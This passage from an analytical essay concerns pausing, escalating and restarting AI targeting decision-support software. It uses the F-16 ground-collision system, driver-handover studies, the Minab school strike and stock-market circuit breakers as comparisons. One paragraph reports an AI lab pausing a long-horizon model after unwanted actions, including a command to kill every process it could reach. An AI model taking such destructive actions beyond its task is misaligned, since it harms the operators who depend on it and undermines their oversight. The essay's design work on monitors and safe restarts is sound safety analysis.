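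However, the guarantee covers only what engineers can define and measure. They can write a precise rule for keeping two aircraft 30 metres apart, but not for recognising a civilian. Simplex could ensure that no order went out for a target within 200 metres of a listed hospital, provided the list and the coordinates were right, but not that the people in a vehicle were combatants. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the main controller but cannot replace it.

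The design works only if the monitor and backup survive the main controller's faults. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If all the parts share an operating system, the protection fails when that system crashes the monitor or the backup. Separate hardware would prevent that failure, but it wouldn't help if both programs made the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of machine-learning components can share design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the risk.

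Shared data may be the most likely weakness in targeting software. A monitor that reads the same outdated list of hospitals as the main model will confirm the model's mistake, even if it runs entirely different code on its own computer. The monitor should have its own data sources where possible. It should be able to block an attack but never start one, so that a fault in the monitor cannot select a target.

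If a target's anomaly score hovers around the trigger level, the switch could also turn the approval function on and off every few seconds, which engineers call chattering. A latched switch prevents this by staying in the backup state until a separate condition is met, such as a person's authorisation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) states that Simplex's success depends on switching logic that is safe without sacrificing too much performance.

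### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) reports that such crashes accounted for about 75% of F-16 deaths.

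The software uses the aircraft's position and speed to predict the path it would follow if it started to recover immediately. It compares that path with a digital terrain map, plus a safety margin. If the two meet, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

Earlier efforts had used height above the ground to judge whether a recovery was needlessly early. Auto GCAS's designers used time, because a height that is safe in level flight can be fatal in a steep dive. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the timing of these pull-ups that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

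The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling. It also doesn't activate when a part it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

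Preventing collisions comes last because a system can't prevent any once pilots have turned it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot who thought a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) note in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* that civilian pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too readily.

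In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and his instructor radioed him three times to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's first save was of a pilot diving steeply to fire at a ground target, according to Air Force Magazine.

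*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page has a date, so one count may be older. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version, says that no F-16 has had this kind of crash in the more than eight years since installation. The laboratory's often-quoted 98% is the share of such crashes that the system can prevent. Lyons and colleagues trace that figure to the design's performance against past accidents.

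There is much less evidence on needless recoveries, and none of these counts of aircraft saved comes with a count of such false alarms. Edwards Air Force Base says engineers adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude margins after 2010 to reduce false alarms, but it gives no rate. LeClair and colleagues report few false alarms with an experimental version for light aircraft, but they tested it for only 61 flight hours.

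Auto GCAS shows that people will accept an automatic intervention that is rare, brief and easy to understand. It has an easier task than a targeting pause, because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. Its recoveries last seconds, while a targeting pause might last hours.

Auto GCAS's rules would also need changing before targeting software could use them. When Auto GCAS detects unreliable data, it does nothing and the pilot keeps flying. A targeting monitor that did nothing would let attacks continue, so outside missile defence it should block them. Auto GCAS can also wait until the last moment because its recovery doesn't need a person. A pause that refers the decision to a person has to start earlier, by at least the time that person needs to respond.

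## Who is called when the system pauses

A pause gives people time, but the doubt that caused it remains until somebody finds out more. An intelligence analyst can check whether a building is still a barracks, but probably can't tell whether last night's software update has a bug. The software should therefore call different people depending on what caused the pause.

### Routing by cause

| Cause of the pause | Whom to call | What they can contribute |
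|---|---|---|
| An old record, or records that conflict | An intelligence analyst who covers the area | A recent image, or an answer from the record's author |
| A doubtful identification | Someone with a different sensor | A second view, such as infrared video of an object that the software labelled in a satellite image |
| Possible civilians nearby | The commander and a legal adviser | A judgment on whether to wait, change the weapon or drop the target |
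| A suspected software fault | The technical team | Test results, a list of recent changes, and an earlier version to go back to |

The commander and the legal adviser often can't see any more of the site than the software could. They decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable, but someone else usually has to count the people there first.

If a nomination has both an old record and a doubtful identification, the software should call both people at once. Checks of 30 and 20 minutes would then take 30 minutes in total instead of 50. Some cases won't fit any row of the table, such as Christo's text message, which needed a translator. A duty officer should take any case the software can't route.

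Someone also needs to be responsible for dealing with each cause of a pause. Before the Minab strike, which hit a school in February 2026, some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to spot old or conflicting intelligence, according to officials quoted in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026). Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A check goes undone if staff expect the software to do it and the supplier expects the staff to do it.

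The technical team may include the supplier's own employees, who have a commercial interest in finding the model sound. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that the state should own the rules for routing, escalation and version control even when a company provides the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units appoint a responsible AI officer to document faults and report them to a higher authority. That officer could be the first to receive reports of suspected software faults and could keep a record independent of the supplier.

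### New information or higher rank

An alternative is to send doubtful cases up the chain of command. Wei and Shu propose that ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to higher levels of review, though their paper is conceptual and includes no tests. A senior commander, unlike a junior analyst, can order another drone pass, postpone an operation and take responsibility for the result. A junior analyst may also hesitate to hold up a general's target.

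The Minab strike is a strong argument against relying on rank alone. US targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and three people told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes on those targets anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The commanders had the authority to approve the strikes, but a warning that a record is old doesn't show what has changed. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. CNN's sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

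Sending the warnings to analysts might not have been enough either. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that analysts had not managed to update every record before the war and had started with mobile and higher-threat sites. A question about a fixed building could have waited in their queue for weeks. The 2019 note also shows that an analyst can find the answer without anyone in targeting learning of it. A reviewer's findings have to go into the record that caused the pause, and the software has to show them with every nomination that uses that record.

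Relying on the people closest to the facts would fit existing military practice. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, the approach that many Western armed forces say they follow. Under it, commanders set the aim and the acceptable risk and leave local decisions to subordinates. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes selecting and validating targets as a critical function for military planners and intelligence analysts.

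The system can call both the person with new information and the commander if the commander decides on the attack only after that person has resolved the doubt. A commander who couldn't wait for an answer would have to ask a superior to release the case, with a written reason. According to CNN, the people in a hurry at Minab also had the power to skip the check.

### What the alert should contain

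The person who takes the case needs four things: the reason for the pause, the evidence for and against the target, the time left, and the options. In Christo's case, the alert might contain the following:

- **Reason:** The text message is in a dialect on which nobody has tested the translation model.
- **Evidence:** The trucks, the phone and a score of seven count in favour. Against them, nobody who knows the dialect has read the message, and the score only just meets the cut-off.
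- **Time left:** The trucks will probably leave in 40 minutes.
- **Options:** Find another translator, send the drone round again, or drop the nomination.

Research on automated cars supports telling the reviewer why the system paused. According to *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026), earlier studies found that drivers had better awareness when the alert gave more information about the hazard, and took control faster when it named the action they had to take. A targeting alert, however, should list the options without recommending one. If it recommends resuming the attack, the reviewer is subject to the same automation bias as with the system's earlier recommendations.

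Extra detail about the software can also do harm. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports an experiment in which transparency led people to report more targets that weren't there when the software aid was right only 33% or 66% of the time, but made no difference when it was right 83% of the time. Many anomaly detectors are weak, so it seems wiser to show the reviewer the photograph and its date before showing how the detector works.

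Urgent alerts should probably make a sound, because targeting staff, like drivers, are already using their eyes for something else. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* that drivers delayed an emergency vehicle by an average of 3.4 seconds after a spoken warning and 5.4 seconds after a written one.

### How long people need to catch up

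Most of the evidence on handovers from automation comes from driving simulators. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment in which 26 people sat in an automated car at 70 mph and took control whenever prompted. With no emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so (Claims Journal, 2017). Drivers busy with another task took longer.

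A larger British study, the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), put 97 people through eight trials each. They watched films, played Tetris, read magazines or did puzzles until a beep and a visual alert told them to take over. Average response times were generally three to five seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. The first type of self-driving system approved under the UK rules allows ten seconds for the user to take over.

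Some people took the wheel before they were ready to drive. At one of the two sites, only 12% to 16% of phone users had fully stopped what they were doing. According to the study's summary, this led to quicker takeovers, but in its figures, people with a handheld phone were slowest on average at both sites. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors, and the researchers suspect that participants didn't know where to find the information they needed. A targeting alert could avoid that problem by automatically opening the relevant image or record.

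Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one collection of 520 takeover cases, the studies' average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A minority of people are far slower than the average, so a deadline based on it would leave them too little time. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer.

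It also finds that too much time can make results worse, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. An analyst who gets an alert three days before a planned strike might likewise put it aside and forget it, so the alert needs a deadline for answering.

These studies measure when people act, but understanding the situation takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan and judge their relative speeds. Accuracy about the layout stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, while accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), a test of emergency handovers with only 15 people, takeover speed did not correlate with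 the number of collisions, but awareness scores partially did.

In the earlier example of a glide bomb, a person had 30 seconds to decide whether to divert it. On this evidence, that might be enough time for someone already watching the target, but probably not for someone called away from another task. Routing by cause therefore works only when there are minutes to spare, and more urgent cases should go to whoever has been following that weapon.

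A targeting analyst would probably need even more time than these drivers, who could see the road as soon as they looked up. The analyst may have to find an image or wait for a satellite to take one.

### If nobody answers

Some cases will go unanswered by their deadline. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), the car announced that it would switch off its automation in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, after which the car stopped.

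A planned strike should stay on hold until someone resolves the alert. Suppose the target is a building and the aircraft takes off in four hours. The analyst could have five minutes to acknowledge the alert before it goes to a deputy, and the two of them could have 30 minutes to resolve it before it goes to the duty officer. If the case is still open an hour before take-off, the staff give the aircraft another task. If someone doesn't respond, the log should record "no answer" rather than approval.

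Holding an attack when nobody answers the pause makes sense here, even though most paused nominations are sound. If nobody answered any of the 65 pauses in the invented day of 1,000 nominations, holding would stop 16 wrong attacks and 49 sound ones. Holding is the better default if a wrong attack is more than about three times as bad as losing a sound one (49 ÷ 16). That condition is easy to meet for a building, because the unit can usually attack it later. It is harder to meet for a person who may disappear, but commanders who wanted such attacks to go ahead by default would have to argue that a wrong attack is less than about three times as bad as losing a sound one.

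In missile defence, the same default could get a ship sunk. If the 49 sound cases were incoming missiles, holding fire on them would be disastrous, but firing on all 65 would be just as unacceptable if the other 16 might be airliners. The default therefore has to depend on the contact's speed and course, as the simpler firing rules described earlier do.

Who is called should also depend on the place and the danger, so the commander should decide this rather than the programmer. CSET similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their units may use decision-support systems, and prepare their forces to adapt the settings as conditions change.

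Hepworth and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Devitt for "advanced control directives", which set out in advance what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations. She took the idea from the care directives that patients write in case they become unable to speak for themselves. A timeout default is a directive of this kind, so it should state which commander gave it, what conditions it covers and when it expires. Without an expiry date, a default of firing that made sense in wartime could still be in force when the ship returned to busy peacetime waters.

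### Staffing the pauses

If each of the 65 pauses takes one person 30 minutes, they need 32.5 staff-hours a day, or slightly more than four people working eight-hour shifts. Routing by cause adds to this because some cases need two people. With an invented mix of causes, the work might look like this:

| Cause | Pauses | People per case | Staff-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old or conflicting records | 30 | 1 | 15 |
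| Doubtful identification | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Possible civilians | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Suspected software fault | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 65 | | 37.5 |

Pauses also happen at night, and keeping one person available in each of the five roles around the clock takes 120 staff-hours a day, more than three times as many as the work itself requires. Staff can do other jobs between pauses if they can stop at once, but the Southampton experiment suggests that they will then be slower to respond.

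Waiting times depend on how the pauses are spread over the day. If they were evenly spaced, one would come every 22 minutes, and two people on duty could keep up easily. If they arrive at random and the reviews vary in length around an average of 30 minutes, the usual queueing formula gives an average wait of about 25 minutes for a review to start. A third person reduces the wait to under four minutes. These figures assume that everyone on duty can handle any case. Routing cases by cause prevents this, so real waits would be longer.

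Delays are worse when pauses come in clusters. Suppose snow makes the images unfamiliar and causes 20 pauses within a few minutes. Three people, each handling one case at a time and taking 30 minutes over it, would need three and a half hours to clear them all, and the last cases would wait three hours for review. If the cases were grouped, as with deliberately provoked pauses, one person could check the effect of the snow while the other two dealt with anything specific to each target.

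There also have to be enough staff to call. A civilian-harm specialist would be a natural person to call about possible civilians, but Straight Arrow News reported that officials had cut Central Command's team of ten such staff to one before refilling a handful of posts. With only one specialist working an eight-hour shift, nobody in that role would be on duty for the other 16 hours of the day.

### False alarms and trust

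People who hear too many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In the experiment by Weibull and colleagues, 80 people drove on a simulated motorway and received three warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. One of the three was false, and about half of the drivers received it first.

At their first real alert, drivers who had already had a false one delayed the vehicle by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was real. By the final alert, when everyone had received one true and one false warning, the two groups averaged 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, too close to count as different. Trust seems to recover quickly after one false alarm, though three alerts can't show what happens after several hundred. A unit could still protect its reviewers' first impressions by testing the detector on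 old cases before the detector starts pausing live ones.

Weibull and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a few false alarms had little effect on drivers, but drivers were affected when most of the alarms were false. In the invented example, three-quarters of the pauses are false alarms.

Professionals may be less affected by false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data from before and after 497 warnings, issued during live operations, that aircraft were getting too close to each other. About 47% were false, but controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft. A commander who receives a warning about an old record has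 no comparable view of the site.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on what rate of false alarms people will tolerate. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warnings that included false alarms whether the system's reliability was high or low. According to the paper, some earlier studies found that people responded more to more reliable systems, while others found similar responses at different false-alarm rates.

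In all of these experiments, people could ignore the warnings. A pause blocks the attack until somebody clears the pause, so a reviewer who no longer trusts the detector would more likely clear cases without checking them.

### When escalation becomes another approval

Most cases a reviewer clears will turn out to be sound, and each one makes the next check seem less necessary. Weibull and colleagues mention an experiment on unreliable alarms in which 10% of participants responded to every alarm or to none, explaining that this left them the most attention for their main task. An analyst with other work to finish could likewise clear every pause caused by an old record.

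Annett and Giordano want "enforced review cycles" for systems that people supervise. But reviewers can go through a compulsory step as mechanically as an optional one, so a unit has to measure whether they still find problems.

Suppose reviewers in the first month spend 30 minutes on each pause and reject 16 of the day's 65 nominations. Three months later, they spend six minutes and reject four. The targeting software may have improved and the reviewers may have become quicker with practice, or they may have stopped examining the nominations. Review times and rejection rates alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

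A more informative figure is the share of cleared cases in which the reviewer added something the software didn't have, such as a newer photograph, a view from another sensor or a human translation. If that share falls towards zero, the reviewers are only approving what was already on the screen. The unit should calculate the share separately for each cause of a pause and each hour of the shift, because careless clearing may happen only with old records or at the end of the night.

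The unit could also plant nominations it knows are wrong, locked so that they can't be attacked, and count how many the reviewers catch. It would need to plant many, because even if the reviewers caught all of the first 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Sending some real cases to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers would give further evidence, since frequent disagreement would mean that at least one of them was often wrong.

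Requests to release a paused case without an answer should be counted separately. If they rise in the first days of a campaign, commanders are again choosing speed over the check, as CNN's sources say they did before Minab. Whoever keeps these figures should not report to the commander whose attacks the pauses delay.

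## Restarting after a pause

A reviewer who finds a recent photograph of a doubtful building can clear that nomination in minutes. A fault in the software or its data takes longer to fix, because it has probably affected other nominations and would recur if the system were switched back on without a repair. Before a restart, staff have to find the affected nominations and check that the repair works.

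### A recovery procedure

Take the earlier example of a ten-year-old record of a building that got this year's date when a clerk copied it into a new database. Once a reviewer notices the wrong date, staff have eight things to do, in this order:

1. Save the logs, the software's version and settings, and a copy of the database as it stood at the pause.
2. Find the cause. Here, the program that the clerk used to copy 400 records gave them all the date of copying.
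3. Search for every nomination, past or pending, that relied on those records, and withdraw it.
4. Restore the original dates and repair the copying program.
5. Retest the software on the cases that exposed the fault, and on ordinary cases in case the repair has broken something else.
6. Run it on live data without letting anybody approve its nominations.
7. Restore its authority in stages, starting with targets where a mistake would do the least harm.
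8. Record who authorised the reset and what evidence they relied on.

Saving the evidence comes first because restarting a program usually erases its working memory. A restart can also make a fault disappear for a while, so nobody learns what caused it. The database can also change within hours. If an analyst corrects the building's date before anyone copies the database, nobody can show which date the software used. The supplier may hold some of the logs, so the military needs contract terms that provide for access to them and for retesting.

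Staff have to search for affected nominations from the start of the fault, which may be long before the pause. If the program copied the records in March and the reviewer noticed the date in June, three months of nominations are in doubt. Staff should also check whatever else the program copied, since the 400 records are only the batch that somebody noticed.

Suppose the search finds 30 nominations, of which 21 are pending, five have approval and four have already led to attacks. Withdrawing a nomination should mean deleting it from the target list, so that the software has to nominate the target again from the corrected record and the commander has to approve the new nomination. If the software only froze the nominations, the five old approvals could take effect again as soon as the pause ended. For the four attacks, staff should reopen the damage assessments, which may rest on the same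 records. If engineers use past nominations to train new models, they have to remove all 30 from the training data.

Pressure to restart will probably be strongest before the repair is finished. Gruetzemacher, writing about much larger AI emergencies, warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat recreates the earlier conditions. If the targeting software restarted before it was repaired, it would go on nominating buildings from ten-year-old records.

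OpenAI followed several of these steps with a very different system, a model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in internal use of the model after unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When it replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor and restored limited access.

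OpenAI published no catch rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved. Its account shows two difficulties with replays. First, a model whose output is partly random won't repeat a mistake every time. If an old fault reappears in 30% of runs, staff need nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it. Second, staff have to decide how to grade the misses. In one action that OpenAI counted as low-severity, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its part of the system. The command did no harm only because it timed out. A targeting unit should grade a missed error by the harm it could have caused.

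### Closed, open and half-open

Programmers also use the term "circuit breaker" for a standard design that stops and restarts a connection between two programs. If an online shop's payment service stops responding, for example, the breaker stops the shop from sending it more requests. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states. The names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that everything is working.

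| State | Online service | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Requests go through while the breaker counts recent failures | Nominations go to the commander while the detectors run |
| Open | The breaker rejects every request at once | The software withholds nominations and people work without it |
| Half-open | A few trial requests go through | A few nominations go through, each after a full independent review |

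When the number of failures within a set period passes a threshold, the breaker opens and a timer starts. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes, but a single failure opens it again and restarts the timer. The half-open state also prevents a sudden flood of requests from reaching a service that has only partly recovered.

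The half-open state would suit the seventh step of the recovery procedure, in which the software regains its authority in stages. The software might start by nominating 20 targets a day, only radars and launchers in open country, and move on to buildings in towns a week later.

It is hard to tell whether a trial has succeeded. A payment service either responds or it doesn't, so the circuit breaker registers the result almost immediately. But a target nomination looks much the same whether it is right or wrong, so people have to check it against evidence the software didn't use.

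They also have to decide how many sound nominations in a row are enough. Ten are weak evidence, since software that got one target in ten wrong would pass that test 35% of the time. A much longer test could keep software paused after it had returned to normal. In the invented day of 1,000 nominations, 2% were wrong even though the software had no particular fault. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, staff would need 149 sound nominations in a row. Software that had returned to its normal 2% would fail that test about 95% of the time. At half an hour each, the reviews would also take about 75 staff-hours, twice the daily total in the earlier staffing example.

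It makes more sense to look for the fault that caused the pause. Staff would use the copied records to check the dates behind every trial nomination, and would halt the software again if they found another wrong date. They would count other errors separately and compare them with the usual rate.

Microsoft suggests that an open circuit breaker can record the requests it rejects and replay them once the service recovers. That is sensible for a payment but would be dangerous in targeting, because a truck that the software nominated six hours ago may have left, and a family may have parked in its place. Targeting software should discard old nominations of anything that can move and start again from current data.

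### Automatic and human resets

*Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) describes a simple software breaker that, like a household one, needs somebody to reset it, and another that tests the connection and resets itself. A targeting pause can safely clear itself only when the software can measure directly that the problem has ended. For example, software that paused because a data link failed can detect when the signal returns, though it should still recheck the nominations that were waiting. It has no such direct way to measure whether a repaired model now recognises clinics.

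The software should never restart just because time has passed. A timer suits an overloaded web server, which may recover once the requests stop, but an outdated record will be just as wrong in five minutes. A falling anomaly score is also weak evidence that the problem has been fixed. If snow caused the pause and the next images come from a valley without snow, the score will drop even though nobody has fixed anything.

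Polly's *Circuit Breaker*, the guide to a programming library, describes a fourth state called "isolated", in which the breaker stays open, blocking calls, until a person closes it. This would be the right default for any targeting pause that covers more than one nomination. The person also has to know what will happen when they end the pause, since a US Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in April 2003 after the battery's launchers came back from standby.

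Sometimes a commander can't wait for the recovery to finish. If rockets are hitting a base and the software that locates the launchers has paused, the commander may reasonably want to use its output anyway. An emergency override would allow this for one function, in one area, for a limited time. The warning would stay on the screen, and the system would log who ordered the override and why.

Expiry matters because people tend to leave a temporary setting alone once it works. In the invented day, lifting all 65 pauses for 24 hours would send 16 wrong nominations to the commander without the extra review, while lifting them for one hour would send fewer than one on average. When the hour ends, the software should pause again, and a different officer should have to approve any extension. Expiry would block only new orders, because a weapon already in flight may have nowhere safe to go.

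An override should also preserve the evidence. Microsoft's design lets an administrator close the breaker and reset the failure count to zero. In targeting software, resetting the count would erase information the technical team may still need to find the cause.

### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges have the best-documented record of automatic pauses, and several of their worst problems came at the restart. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager's program was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, as finding that the program sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell rapidly, while investors trading for longer-term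 reasons together sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with the recovery, saying it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Although the company has an interest in that explanation, slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. Nobody can know, however, what prices would have done without it.

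The source of the selling was still active after the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* adds that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. The market could recover with the program still running because buyers came back. Nothing comparable would offset a faulty targeting model's mistakes, so resuming attacks before fixing the cause would be much more dangerous.

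The five-second pause may also have been long enough only because no major news broke during the crash. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after a big news event. People would then need time to find out what had happened, and a targeting reviewer usually needs that time too.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

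The five-second halt applied only to futures. In June 2010, the SEC approved trial pauses for individual stocks, and in May 2012 it approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain the trigger in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. Each stock had a price band around a reference price, which followed the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For the most heavily traded stocks, the band was 5% either way for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes. If the best quoted price stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that stock stopped for at least five minutes.

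On Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, the system halted trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* attributes 1,058 of the halts to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people buy and sell like shares. That is an average of more than three halts per product. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 to the same 327 products, an average of nearly four. Either way, trading in many of them stopped again soon after it restarted.

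Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. SEC staff partly blamed the restart rules of NYSE Arca, which lists many exchange-traded funds. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the exchange limited how far a price could move when trading reopened, which slowed the rebound and may have caused further delays.

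For example, a fund's holdings might be worth $38 a share when panic has pushed its price down to $28. If each reopening allows a rise of at most 10%, the price can go to $30.80, then $33.88, then $37.27, and can reach $38 only at the fourth reopening. With a five-minute halt before each reopening, the recovery takes 20 minutes, even though everybody already knows the right price.

Targeting software could make the same mistake if its detectors treated a recovery as an anomaly. After a six-hour pause, staff might release the whole backlog of bridges and other fixed targets at once. The number of nominations per hour would jump, and the drift detector could halt the system again. Releasing the backlog gradually would avoid this while keeping the detector on.

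Another breaker, which would have stopped the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, didn't trigger because it relied on old data. The official index fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. According to the SEC's explanation, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index took each company's price from its main exchange, and by 9:35 a.m. the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so it probably understated the fall. An anomaly detector that reads an outdated list of hospitals has the same weakness. It's unclear whether a halt would have helped, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

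Each exchange also had its own way of reopening a stock. The ICI, the trade association for US funds, argued that this lack of coordination may have added to the volatility. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists later changes, including wider price limits at reopening and automatic extensions when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. Under an amendment in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan* (2017), a pause lasts until the stock's main exchange has reopened trading using its established procedure.

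The end of a trading pause now depends on a condition as well as elapsed time, and one stock exchange leads the restart. Armed forces would need a similar rule if several headquarters used the same model. Otherwise one headquarters could resume nominating targets while another was still tracing the fault, and both might send orders to the same aircraft.

### When people see a halt coming

China's experience with a market-wide circuit breaker was much worse. Its rules stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. The index reached both levels on 4 January 2016, the first day of trading under the rules, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

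The two levels were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. The US levels are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the first level on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time, but the index never reached the second level. It still ended three of those four days more than 7% down, but investors were responding to real bad news, which a pause could not change.

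Economists call the rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect. In the mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024), prices become more volatile as they approach the trigger, and the circuit breaker makes them more likely to reach it. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath used Nasdaq order data and found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The pauses helped prices adjust to new information, but they also increased volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices.

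Nobody has tested for a magnet effect in targeting, but one could plausibly arise. In the earlier drift example, the alarm sounded when a running total exceeded 8. If staff could see that the total had reached 7, they might hurry to approve attacks before the software stopped them, and so spend the least time reviewing the least reliable nominations.

Hiding the total from the people who approve attacks would help, although the technical team still needs to see it. It would also help if a drift alarm suspended every approval made since the drift began, except where the weapon was already on its way, because approvers would then gain much less by rushing.

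### When only one side stops

Unlike a trading pause, a military pause stops only one side. During the five-second pause in E-Mini trading in 2010, nobody could push the price any lower. If a targeting system stops for five hours, the enemy can use that time to move launchers or prepare an attack.

Traders also help a halted market restart by using the pause to submit new orders, which supply the missing buyers. When targeting software pauses, the people being targeted have no reason to help resolve the pause and may try to prolong it.

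Even a circuit breaker that applied to both armies could be unfair. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes that its treaty-based version could favour an aggressor who achieved the main military aims without triggering it. The center suggests measuring escalation in a way that also counts subtler forms of aggression, and perhaps letting defenders respond in proportion. The breaker would leave intelligence and surveillance running, so commanders could see what the other side was doing.

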